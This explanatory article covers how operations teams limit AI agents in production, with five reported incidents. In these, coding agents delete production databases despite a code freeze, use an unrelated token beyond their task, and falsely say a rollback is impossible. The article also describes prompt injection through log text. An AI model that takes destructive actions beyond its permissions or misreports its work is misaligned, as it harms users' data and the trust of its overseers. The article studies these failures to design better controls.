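# How operations teams restrict what AI agents may do in production environments

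## How production changes are controlled, and what an agent alters

An operations team monitors software systems, repairs them when they fail, and decides how to roll out new versions and settings. AI agents have begun to do parts of this work. They read logs, query databases, and propose changes to servers and networks, and at some companies they make those changes themselves. The access that lets an agent repair a service usually lets it damage the service too, so operations teams limit what the agent may do. Teams developed most of these limits earlier, to control changes made by people.

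Production is the set of systems that serve real users and hold real data. Staging is a copy of production for testing. It should share no data or credentials with production, so that a mistake in staging may waste time but does no other harm. Every person or program that works on either one has an identity, such as a user account, and proves it with a credential, which can be a password, key or token. Permissions define which actions an identity may perform on which resources. In a cloud service, the system that checks each request against those permissions is called identity and access management (IAM).

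The examples from here on use an invented online shop. It rents computers from a cloud provider, where it has separate accounts for staging, production and backups. Each account has its own resources and permissions, and a credential from one does not work in another unless someone grants it access. The checkout service takes customers' payments and records their orders. It runs in production as 40 identical instances on Kubernetes, a system that runs copies of a program across a group of machines and replaces copies that fail. The orders database receives 120 new orders a minute.

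### Why teams control changes

Roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's first book on site reliability engineering (SRE). SRE is the practice of giving operations work to software engineers and expecting them to automate it. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of postmortems, the written reviews that follow an incident. Between 2010 and 2017, new program versions triggered 37% of the outages, new configuration 31%, and hardware 2%. The configuration figure matters here because settings are much of what an operations agent would edit.

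Google is a single, unusual company. *Incidents*, a practitioner's analysis of incidents at his own workplace, found that changes triggered about a third of the impact, and that software deployments made up about half of that third. He measured impact, whereas Google counted outages, and he warns that another sample might show different triggers. The exact share is therefore uncertain, though changes were the largest trigger in both sources. Neither source gives the risk of a single change, because neither counts the changes that went well.

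A team could avoid most of these outages by changing nothing, but its product would soon not be worth running. Google therefore agrees in advance on how much failure is acceptable. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for how reliably a service should work over some period, and the error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows. A service that aims for 99.99% availability, for example, may be unavailable 0.01% of the time. Suppose the shop wants 99.9% of orders to succeed over thirty days. It takes about 5.2 million orders in that time, so about 5,200 may fail, and a complete failure of the checkout would use up the error budget in 43 minutes. While some budget remains, developers can release quickly and take risks. Once it runs out, releases stop, although Google admits that developers may not accept this unless their management orders it.

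Error budgets measure only failures that users notice at the time, and this limitation becomes important with agents. If someone deletes last year's order records, every new order may still succeed, leaving the budget unchanged.

### The path of a change

Say an engineer at the shop wants the checkout service to wait five seconds for the payment provider instead of two. She edits a configuration file in a version-control system, which records each edit and its author, and proposes the edit to her colleagues. One of them reads it and asks why she chose five seconds. Automated tests run, and then a deployment pipeline, a program that carries a change through a fixed series of steps, installs the new setting in staging and runs a few test purchases.

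The pipeline next applies the setting to 2 of the 40 production instances and monitors them for ten minutes. This is a canary, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. The two instances handle about 6 of the 120 orders a minute. If the new setting breaks every order, the shop loses about 60 orders during the canary, where a full rollout would have lost 1,200 in the same time. A canary is much less likely to catch a subtle fault. If the setting spoils one order in a hundred, there is about a 55% chance that all 60 canary orders go through and nobody notices a problem.

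If the canary looks healthy, the pipeline moves on to 10 instances, then 20, then all 40, while monitoring software compares error rates before and after. If errors rise, the pipeline rolls back the change by restoring the previous setting. Some teams instead use blue/green deployment, in which they build a complete second copy of the service, switch users to it and keep the old copy idle in case they need to switch back.

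*Change Enablement in the Cloud* (2024), from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends building a company's change rules into the pipeline so that no change deploys automatically until every required step is complete. AWS acknowledges that completing these steps does not prove a change harmless. It also says every type of automated change should include a plan for reversing it, though some changes are hard to reverse. The shop can put its timeout back to two seconds in a minute, but if a new version of the checkout service deletes a column from the orders database, reinstalling the old version does not bring the column back.

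These controls do not depend on people making changes by hand. Google argues for removing people from repetitive steps because they get tired and stop paying attention to familiar tasks. Fast automation in production is not new, but a deployment script follows steps that one person wrote and another could review before it ran.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Following the full procedure would be excessive for a routine restart and dangerous during an outage, so many companies sort changes using the scheme in ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services.

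| Kind of change | Who authorizes it | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Someone approved the procedure in advance; no new approval each time | Restarting one checkout instance by the written procedure |
| Normal | A reviewer or other designated authority, after an assessment in proportion to the risk | Adding a column to the orders database |
| Emergency | A designated authority, by a shortened route, with full review afterwards | Reversing a release that stops customers from paying |

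In practice, the strictness of change control varies widely. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2024), the documentation for a common change-tracking product, requires two levels of approval for a normal change. An emergency change skips peer review and goes straight to the change advisory board, a group that weighs and authorizes risky changes. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a current university policy, follows ITIL 4 in favouring approval closer to the work, by a colleague or even by automated tests, with the board advising on high-impact changes. AWS goes further and suggests that good tests and automatic rollback can turn many normal changes into standard ones, though it also sells the tools for doing this. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained* reports that the newer edition of ITIL keeps the existing management practices by name, with revised guides due in the second half of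 2026.

A standard change is pre-approved because it has a documented procedure with repeatable steps and a record of success. Pre-approval would let an agent work without waiting for anyone, but an agent given the task "fix the slow checkout" chooses its steps anew each time and might restart one instance or all forty. An operations team can reasonably treat the agent's restarts as standard changes only if some system other than the model enforces a set procedure, for example by allowing one restart at a time and blocking the next until the first instance is healthy again.

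### What an operations agent is

An operations agent is a language model with tools that let it inspect or change running systems. This includes coding agents that have been given such tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in general as models that act on computer systems for a user by calling tools in a loop.

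An agent runs in a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a request for the last ten minutes of checkout logs. The program runs the tool with whatever credentials the program holds, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of another request. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to offer tools and data sources to a model.

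The model only produces text, and the surrounding program uses its credentials to access the database. An agent's authority, meaning the set of actions it can carry out, therefore depends on its tools and credentials, regardless of its instructions. If the shop's agent holds a credential that can delete the orders table, it has the authority to do so, even if everyone involved thinks of it as a log-reading assistant.

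### Which assumptions stop holding

Customary change control makes assumptions about the operator, most obviously about speed. If an engineer restarts one of 40 checkout instances every thirty seconds, and each needs a minute to come back, she never has more than two down and can see whether the first recovered before she restarts the third. An agent with the same permission that restarts one every two seconds has 30 of the 40 down after one minute. A central worry in *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of Google's own use of AI in operations, is that the blast radius of an agent's failure, or how much of the service it damages, can be larger than a human operator's, and that the damage can spread faster.

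When an action is blocked, an engineer usually takes the "access denied" message as a sign to ask somebody, but an agent processes it like any other tool output and may well try a different tool or credential next. Teams partly want this persistence. At the highest level of autonomy that Papapanagiotou and colleagues define, an agent tries alternative remedies when the first one fails. They are describing ineffective repairs rather than refused permissions, but a model probably won't distinguish the two reliably. People also work around controls. Google describes developers who responded to launch reviews by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips", although they did this over months and their colleagues could see it happening.

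An agent investigating a fault reads logs, support tickets and error messages, and outsiders can write some of that text. A customer of the shop could type into the delivery-notes field that the correct fix for this error is to delete all pending orders. The checkout service would log the note, and the agent would read it there. In an attack like this, called prompt injection, the model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. An engineer would dismiss the note, but a model receives its task and the log as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey.

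Christodorescu and colleagues explain that filtering out all such influence is not an option because agents need to take direction from what they read. A tool's documentation, for example, has to change how an agent uses the tool. Whether text makes a useful adjustment or an attack depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents track the source poorly.

The last assumption that agents undermine is that whoever makes a change is accountable for it. Under the rule "you build it, you run it", which AWS endorses, the team that ships a service also has to support it, and the prospect of being woken at night makes people careful. An agent faces neither that disruption nor the risk of losing a job. Responsibility for its actions stays with the people who gave it access, who may have been doing something else when it acted. Still, mature operations teams never relied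 on personal caution alone. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises assuming that the people in an incident were intelligent and well-intentioned. Since a team cannot "fix" people, it should change their surroundings, among other things by having software check operational decisions automatically, and this advice applies almost unchanged to agents.

### Instructions and enforced controls

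The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write instructions in its prompt, such as "never delete backups" or "ask before touching production". These instructions influence the model's output, but an enforced control is a limit that a system outside the model imposes, and it holds whatever the model produces. If the shop's agent has no credential for the backup account, a request to delete a backup fails, whether it came from a mistake, a misreading or instructions an attacker planted in a log.

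Christodorescu and colleagues explain the distinction in terms of probability. A rule that exists only in a model's training or prompt holds some of the time, depending on the input and the context. In their example, a model correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, and attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. Even without an attacker, an agent that has a hundred independent occasions to break the rule, and a 99% chance of keeping it each time, has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once. An attacker raises that chance by searching for inputs that make the rule fail.

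Enforced controls also have weaknesses. Someone has to configure them correctly, and they act on a request's contents rather than its purpose. A database permission can allow or forbid deleting rows from the orders table, but it applies equally to a sensible clean-up of abandoned test orders and the deletion of this morning's sales. Allowing only the clean-up requires a narrower tool that deletes only test orders. Christodorescu and colleagues regard how specific the rules should be as an open research problem, because rules about individual clicks and keystrokes break easily and broad rules may not correspond to anything concrete. The right permissions also change with the task. An agent that has to comment on one issue in a bug tracker needs write access only to that issue's comment box, and nobody knows which issue it will be until the request arrives.

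Prompts are therefore still useful for guiding the agent within the enforced limits. The shop can tell its agent to prefer restarting an instance over changing its configuration, and an occasional lapse does little harm if the shop could tolerate either action going wrong. A rule that must never be broken, such as "Never delete the backups", should instead be enforced through the backup account's permissions.

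## What publicized incidents show about missing controls

Five incidents between July 2025 and July 2026 are publicly documented in enough detail to trace events from the agent's task to the damage. In each one, the agent used a credential that could delete part of a production system, and nothing outside the model stopped it. Most of the accounts come from the people and companies involved, several of whom were arguing about blame at the time. The accounts disagree on some important points.

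### A code freeze that nothing enforced

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for people building software businesses. In July 2025 he was making an app for SaaStr with Replit, a service in which an agent writes and runs a program the user describes in a chat. By SaaStr's account, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day of the project, the agent still deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

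80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent later named the command as `npm run db:push`. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post for the database-tool company Prisma, that such commands change a database's structure to match the description in the program's code and delete any data that no longer fits. Developers normally use them on test databases, where losing data does little harm. Lemkin's project had a single database for testing and live use, an arrangement that SaaStr admits nobody there had imagined.

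The freeze existed only as text in the chat, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one. To enforce a freeze at the online shop, the deployment pipeline would reject new changes and IAM would withdraw the agent's write permissions until the freeze ended. This would have saved Lemkin's data on the ninth day, and a separate production database, with a credential the agent did not have, would have protected it on the other eight days too. In a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, conceded that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating development and production databases.

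The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and its false answer almost kept the company from recovering the data. An operations team that asks an agent whether a backup exists should check the answer in the backup system itself.

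### Credentials with more access than the task needed

The cause of the second incident is disputed. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that shows customers their cloud spending. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also told the newspaper that this was the second disruption in recent months to involve one of the company's AI tools. According to The Stack, one senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

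In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions that the engineer was using. Amazon said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the report of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. In comments that The Decoder collected, Amazon called the presence of an AI tool a coincidence and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

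The two versions conflict less than they first appear to. Amazon's rebuttal does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper's account also implies that the role was too broad, because Kiro could not have deleted anything without permission. In either version, a narrower role would have prevented the interruption. Neither side offers evidence on the remaining question of whether an engineer with the same permissions would have deleted the whole environment to solve the same problem. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, although The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

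Excess permissions did far more visible damage at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database sits, and found the token it needed in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and did not know that it could also delete production volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request that deleted the production database and the backups attached to the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

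The deletion probably happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though press reports differ on the date. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) gives Saturday. Crane, who was in the best position to know, wrote in a post on Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives Friday.

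Crane and Railway disagree more seriously about the token. Crane says that every Railway token in effect carries full rights. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

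They may both be partly right. The narrower tokens restrict where they work, but apart from a separate scheme for outside apps, Abdelwahab does not describe any that restrict which actions they allow, such as only changing domains. If Crane needed to manage domains in production, a token for the production project might still have been able to delete the volume. A token for staging alone should have failed to delete it.

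The PocketOS case also shows that the shop's separate accounts for staging and production offer no protection if an engineer leaves a production token in a file on the machine where the agent runs. The agent can then do whatever the token allows, even though nobody granted it that authority. PocketOS needed both to narrow the token's permissions and to keep the token away from the agent.

Railway's API, its interface for programs, had no further safeguard. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older API route that the agent called deleted it immediately. Abdelwahab compares the agent's request to one from a deployment script, which the API would also have carried out. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

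When Crane wrote his post, more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether the data could be recovered. He had restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that the API route had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups off site. Crane and Railway's chief executive both told the press that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, but more than a day had already passed since the deletion.

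PocketOS was fortunate that its deletion removed a whole volume. Another Railway customer, who had lost tables through a command inside a database, asked for the same recovery in a help forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that the two situations were very different, because Railway had a snapshot to protect against the deletion of a whole volume.

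### Destructive commands with the wrong target

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. It lost its course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes a longer chain of events on the night of 26 February 2026 that he could have stopped at several points.

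Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to AWS with Terraform. Terraform creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a written description, and it keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages. Claude advised him to keep the site separate from the course platform, but he put both in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev's state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder, which contained the state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison.

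The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice. It then reported that it could not finish the clean-up resource by resource and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. Earlier that evening, the command would have removed only the duplicates. But the old state file listed the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers. The automated snapshots also disappeared from Grigorev's account.

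Grigorev was present throughout, but human supervision failed because he found the agent's explanation logical and approved the deletion without reading the list of what Terraform was about to delete. That list would have named the production database. Terraform normally prints it and waits for confirmation, but according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. A separate AWS account for the new site would have been a stronger protection, since it would have worked even if he was too tired to read the list.

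To get a quick answer, Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which adds about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS support found a snapshot that he could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He now reviews every plan and runs every Terraform command himself.

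Five months later, a developer lost a database to a command that appeared harmless. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July 2026. One summary listed there gives early August, which cannot be right because two articles described the loss on 30 July. The more detailed one is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post.

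The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database, hosted by Supabase, and let the agent run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma replays the recorded history of changes in a disposable second database, called a shadow database. As Madden explains, Prisma erases the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. With hosted services, the user often has to supply the shadow database's address by hand, and the agent supplied the address of the production database.

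Prisma therefore erased the production database and began to rebuild it from an outdated history. According to Antipov, all 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were missing after the rebuild because the old history did not include them. The agent stopped and reported the damage. Backups and other sources supplied much of the missing content, and the developer had to rebuild the rest.

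An approver might well have approved this command, because its name suggests a harmless comparison and the danger came from one address in its settings. A filter that blocks words such as "drop" or "delete" would also have missed it. The agent should have had a separate test database and no credential that could remove tables from the live one. Without that credential, Prisma could not have erased the live database, whatever settings the agent used.

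Madden blames catastrophes like this on tools rather than agents. He is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, but his argument has some force, and it counts against his company's older product. In another case he cites, an agent responded to a warning about a change to the database's structure by dropping 87 tables. The configuration pointed to production, and error messages in tools of this kind name the option that skips the warning, which gives an agent its next step. Madden accepts that a safer tool has limits, because a program that has a database's credentials can connect to it directly and run anything.

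### Why an agent's confession is not evidence

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain why it had happened. The agent listed rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing", and many headlines treated the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" in much the same way.

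When someone asks an agent to explain itself, the model generates a likely continuation of the conversation. The conversation usually includes the commands the agent ran, so the reply can report those correctly, but the conversation contains no separate record of why the model produced them. An accusing question also tends to prompt an apology. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* recounts that when Lemkin asked the Replit agent to rate the catastrophe, it gave itself 95 out of 100, a score that was not based on any measurement.

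Some of the agents' statements are wrong in ways that anyone can check. The Replit agent said it had destroyed months of work, and 80 Level repeated this in its headline, but SaaStr puts the whole effort at nine days. The PocketOS agent admitted breaking a rule against destructive commands in git, a version-control tool. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not apply.

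An agent's quick report can still be useful. The Opus 5 agent told its user within minutes that the database was gone, which he could confirm himself. To establish the cause, however, a team needs the provider's request log, the commands that ran and the credential's permissions. In the PocketOS case, Crane and Railway agree on the request and the token used to make it, and those two facts explain how the deletion was possible without relying on the agent's confession.

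### What the cases cannot show

These five incidents don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published the total number of agent sessions on production systems. The developer in the Opus 5 case complained that older models had never erased his database, but that is one person's experience with one project.

Some failures are also more likely to be publicized than others. The story of a founder who loses everything in nine seconds spreads, while an agent that slowly corrupts a few records may never attract attention. Large companies seldom describe their internal failures, and the Kiro case became public because employees talked to a newspaper. Longer lists have the same problem. Cyera, a security vendor, has collected 188 cases, but the total depends on what it counts as an incident, and it has a commercial reason to find many. Even a complete list of failures would leave out the sessions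 in which nothing went wrong.

The cases also cannot show whether people would have done better, because that would require comparing people and agents on similar tasks with the same permissions. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it makes such tools, and the evidence may be missing only because nobody has made the comparison. In Grigorev's case, his own decisions contributed at least as much to the loss as the agent's commands.

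A team can still learn from these incidents without knowing how common they are. For example, before any agent has access to a token for managing domains, the team can check whether that token can also delete a database.

| Incident | Credential used | Missing control | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr and Replit, July 2025 | The agent's built-in access to the project's only database | A separate production database; an enforced freeze | Rollback worked, although the agent had called it impossible |
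| AWS Cost Explorer and Kiro, December 2025 | An engineer's role with broader permissions than expected | A narrower role; peer review for production access | Interruption ended after 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |
| DataTalks.Club and Claude Code, February 2026 | The developer's own access to AWS | A separate account; a person reading the deletion list; independent backups | AWS restored a snapshot after 24 hours |
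| PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026 | A token for managing domains, found in an unrelated file | A token limited to its task and out of the agent's reach; a delay before deletion | Railway restored the data after more than 30 hours |
| Personal website and Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Direct access to the live database, granted by the developer | A separate test database; no right to remove live tables | Partial, from backups and other sources |

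## Deciding which actions the agent may take

An operations team should list the actions it will permit before creating a credential for the agent. Otherwise the credential determines what the agent can do, perhaps without anyone knowing everything it allows. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, Crane would never have stored the domain token at PocketOS if he had known what else it allowed.

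The shop's engineers can build most of the list from their written procedures and the commands people ran during recent incidents, recording each action together with its inputs. "Change the number of checkout instances" is too vague, because it covers both adding five and going down to none. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a design for running agents safely on Kubernetes and likewise argues that the harm in scaling a service to zero comes from the number, so a list of permitted tools would not prevent it. The design also refuses any tool call that no rule allows, which is a sensible default for actions nobody thought of.

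A command can be more dangerous than its name suggests. In July 2026, a `prisma migrate` command that looked like a harmless comparison erased a live database. Antipov recommends asking for confirmation before any `prisma migrate` command, as for commands that explicitly delete data. That rule would have paused the comparison until somebody approved it.

### Grading each action

The team then grades each action by whether it can be undone, how much it can damage (its blast radius), and which environment it affects. Combining these grades into one risk score can hide a bad grade on one property behind a good grade on another. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares two repairs that are each 70% likely to work. On scales from 0 to 1, restarting a database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25,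 while clearing a cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

One program sets separate limits on an action's blast radius, its irreversibility and the program's uncertainty about the result, and rejects any action that exceeds one of them. In one test, a network fault hit a payment service. The standard procedure was to restart the service, which might have corrupted payments in progress. The restart scored 0.59 for irreversibility, above the limit of 0.55, so the program drained the service's connections instead and resolved the fault in 52 seconds.

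Dai and colleagues tested the program on a benchmark of 41 services with injected faults. Merging the grades into one score raised the rate of repairs that failed or made matters worse from 11.2% to 15.2%. The merged version also passed fewer decisions to a person (15% against 37%), so some of the difference may be due to caution rather than better grading. But two other methods that treat risk as a single quantity also did worse than the program when the researchers tuned them to ask for help about as often. The shop can apply this without decimals by grading actions low, medium or high, as long as one high grade is enough to hold an action back.

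### Four possible outcomes

Each action gets one of four outcomes in each environment. "Automatic" means the agent may go ahead, and "notify" means it may go ahead while the system tells a person. "Approve" means the action waits until an authorized person approves it. "Deny" means the system refuses the agent's request, although a person may still do the work by the usual route.

Podala Narasimha assigns these outcomes by kind of action and environment:

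| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (suggest a change or do a dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic; a person reviews and merges the change |
| Act (change something) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Approval | Approval | Denied |

A dry run works out what a change would do without making it. The table is one researcher's proposal, and the paper reports no measurements of how well it works. The paper's sample rules are stricter than its table. One set has no rule that permits restarts outside production, so it would block a restart in staging that the table allows. Another set blocks agents from deleting any workload in any environment. These mismatches only block actions that the table allows, but the opposite mismatch could let an agent take actions in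 production that the table forbids. A team that adopts such a table should therefore attempt one action from every cell and check that the system responds as the table specifies.

### Google's autonomy levels

An autonomy level states which steps, from investigation to action, an agent may take without a person. Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out five levels for Google:

| Level | Steps that software takes | Steps left to a person |
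|---|---|---|
| L0, Manual | Monitor | Investigate, mitigate, actuate, self-direct |
| L1, Assisted | Monitor, investigate | Mitigate, actuate, self-direct |
| L2, Partial | Monitor, investigate, actuate | Mitigate, self-direct |
| L3, High | Monitor, investigate, mitigate, actuate | Self-direct |
| L4, Full | All five | None |

Actuating means carrying out a change, and self-directing means working through an incident in several steps and adapting along the way. The paper's table has a column for each of the five steps, but the text differs slightly from the table. The text calls the "Mitigate" column "Approval", which fits L2 better, because at that level software carries out a change once a person has approved it. The text also describes L0 as entirely human-driven, although the table assigns monitoring to software.

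One agent can work at several levels. Google's incident agent, AI Operator, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The level can also drop when conditions change. Draining a cell (taking it out of the load balancer so that it receives no traffic) may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk when regional traffic peaks. Software between the agent and production checks current conditions at each request. If the risk is too high, it lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks a person. The shop could do the same with restarts during its biggest sale of the year.

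Both schemes match the ITIL types of change fairly well. At L0 and L1 a person makes the change, so the usual rules for people apply. L2 and "approval" in the Kubernetes table correspond to a normal change. L3 corresponds to a standard change because Google restricts it to specific, well-defined scenarios. "Automatic" and "notify" also correspond to a standard change where the agent changes something. L4 has no ITIL equivalent because the agent may devise its own steps for an incident that no procedure covers.

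Neither scheme has a separate category for emergency changes. During an outage, the operations team can let the on-call engineer approve an action alone, but the agent still may not do anything on the "deny" list.

### Write access only in staging

Many teams could start by letting the agent make changes in staging but only read data and propose changes in production. The shop's agent can then reproduce a checkout fault, restart instances, edit settings and run a database migration (a change to the database's structure) on test orders without waiting for anyone. A person or the deployment pipeline takes the finished fix to production. However, staging has little traffic and data, so a fix that works there may still fail in production at 120 orders a minute.

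The arrangement protects customers only if staging is separate from production. PocketOS's agent was working on a staging task when it deleted the production database, and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* points out that nothing separated staging from production for that action. The shop should test the separation before relying on it.

The most urgent check is for shared tokens. An engineer logs in where the agent runs, collects every credential she can find there, and tries a harmless change in production with each one, such as creating an empty table. If she tested only the credential intended for the agent, she would miss a token in an unrelated file. Every attempt should fail. A failure rules out only that one action, so she also reads the provider's list of what each credential permits.

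To find shared storage, she compares the volume identifiers in the two accounts to make sure none appears in both. She then places an order under an invented name in staging and searches for it in production. If the order appears there, staging's connection string (the address and password a program uses to reach its database) points to production. Comparing the strings is less reliable because two different strings can lead to the same database. She should also check every database address in the settings, including those for temporary databases, since one misplaced address was enough to erase the website's data in July.

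Customer data copied into staging is easy to overlook because it doesn't break anything. If staging contains real customers' email addresses, the agent can read personal data, and a test of the order confirmations might email those customers. Using invented customers avoids both problems. The shop can automate its checks of staging, run them every night, and withdraw the agent's write access if one fails.

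### How Replit separated its databases

heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production when SaaStr lost its data. The Stack quotes a post by Replit's chief executive saying that engineers worked over the weekend to start separating the three automatically. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode, in which users can work with the agent without risking live code.

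The change took time to reach everyone. In a Replit forum thread titled *Development Database?*, a user asks why that label has appeared on a database that holds live customer data. According to the reply, only the interface had changed so far, and Replit would split the databases of existing apps later. In the meantime, an agent or engineer who trusted the label could have treated real data as disposable.

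According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. It can edit the development database freely, and for most apps it can read production data through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies the development database's structural changes to production. Before applying them, it flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of production with the changes applied, and waits for approval.

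Replit's agent can still affect production through a change that a person approves without reading closely. For example, if the user does not confirm a column rename when Replit asks, the column's data is lost. Under the older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps wrote to the same database. Replit did not shut down those shared databases until June 2026, almost a year after SaaStr's loss. The documentation also warns that an app may use another database that the user connected. Replit's restriction probably does not protect that database.

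### The shop's list

After testing that its own staging environment is separate, the shop settles on this list:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Possible damage in production | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read checkout logs and error rates | Nothing to undo | None to the service; logs may expose customer data | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a settings change | Yes | None until a person accepts it | Automatic | Automatic |
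| Clear the product-page cache | Yes, it refills | Slow pages for a few minutes | Automatic | Notify |
| Restart one checkout instance | Yes, in about a minute | Orders in progress on 1 of 40 instances | Automatic | Notify, with a rate limit |
| Add up to 10 checkout instances | Yes | A higher bill and more load on the database | Automatic | Notify |
| Remove checkout instances | Yes, but not the orders lost meanwhile | Up to 120 orders a minute | Automatic | Approve; deny below 30 instances |
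| Return checkout to its previous version | Usually | Up to 120 orders a minute | Automatic | Approve |
| Delete a column from the orders database | In staging only | That column's data for every past order | Automatic | Deny |
| Delete a database, volume or backup | In staging only | All order records | Approve | Deny |
| Change the agent's own permissions | Yes, if anyone notices | Whatever the new permissions allow | Deny | Deny |

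The shop lets the agent clear the cache, restart an instance or add instances without approval and tells a person afterward, because each action has a small effect and is easy to undo. Podala Narasimha would require approval for every change in production.

Deleting a database column is hard to classify because the risk depends on where the command runs. In staging, the shop can rebuild the test orders in minutes, so a mistake does little harm. In production, the command destroys real data. Restoring last night's backup would bring the column back, but it would also discard every order placed since the backup, or 43,200 orders after six hours. A successful run in staging shows that the command works, but not whether anyone still needs the data. The agent may therefore write the migration and try it in staging, but a person decides whether to run it in production.

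### Repeated actions and rate limits

Restarting an instance is also a hard case, because a series of individually harmless restarts can leave too few instances running, and a rule that checks one request at a time would allow them all. Suppose each instance can process at most four orders a minute, so the shop needs 30 of its 40 to keep up. An agent that restarts one every two seconds leaves too few after 20 seconds, when it restarts the eleventh.

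The shop makes each restart wait until the last restarted instance is healthy. It also sets a rate limit of five restarts an hour, so the agent can't keep restarting instances in rotation all day. The limit has to be on instances rather than requests, because Kubernetes can restart a whole service in response to one command. It also has to cover all agents and tools together, or two agents could make ten restarts an hour. Google builds such limits into its infrastructure tools, where they apply to people as well as agents.

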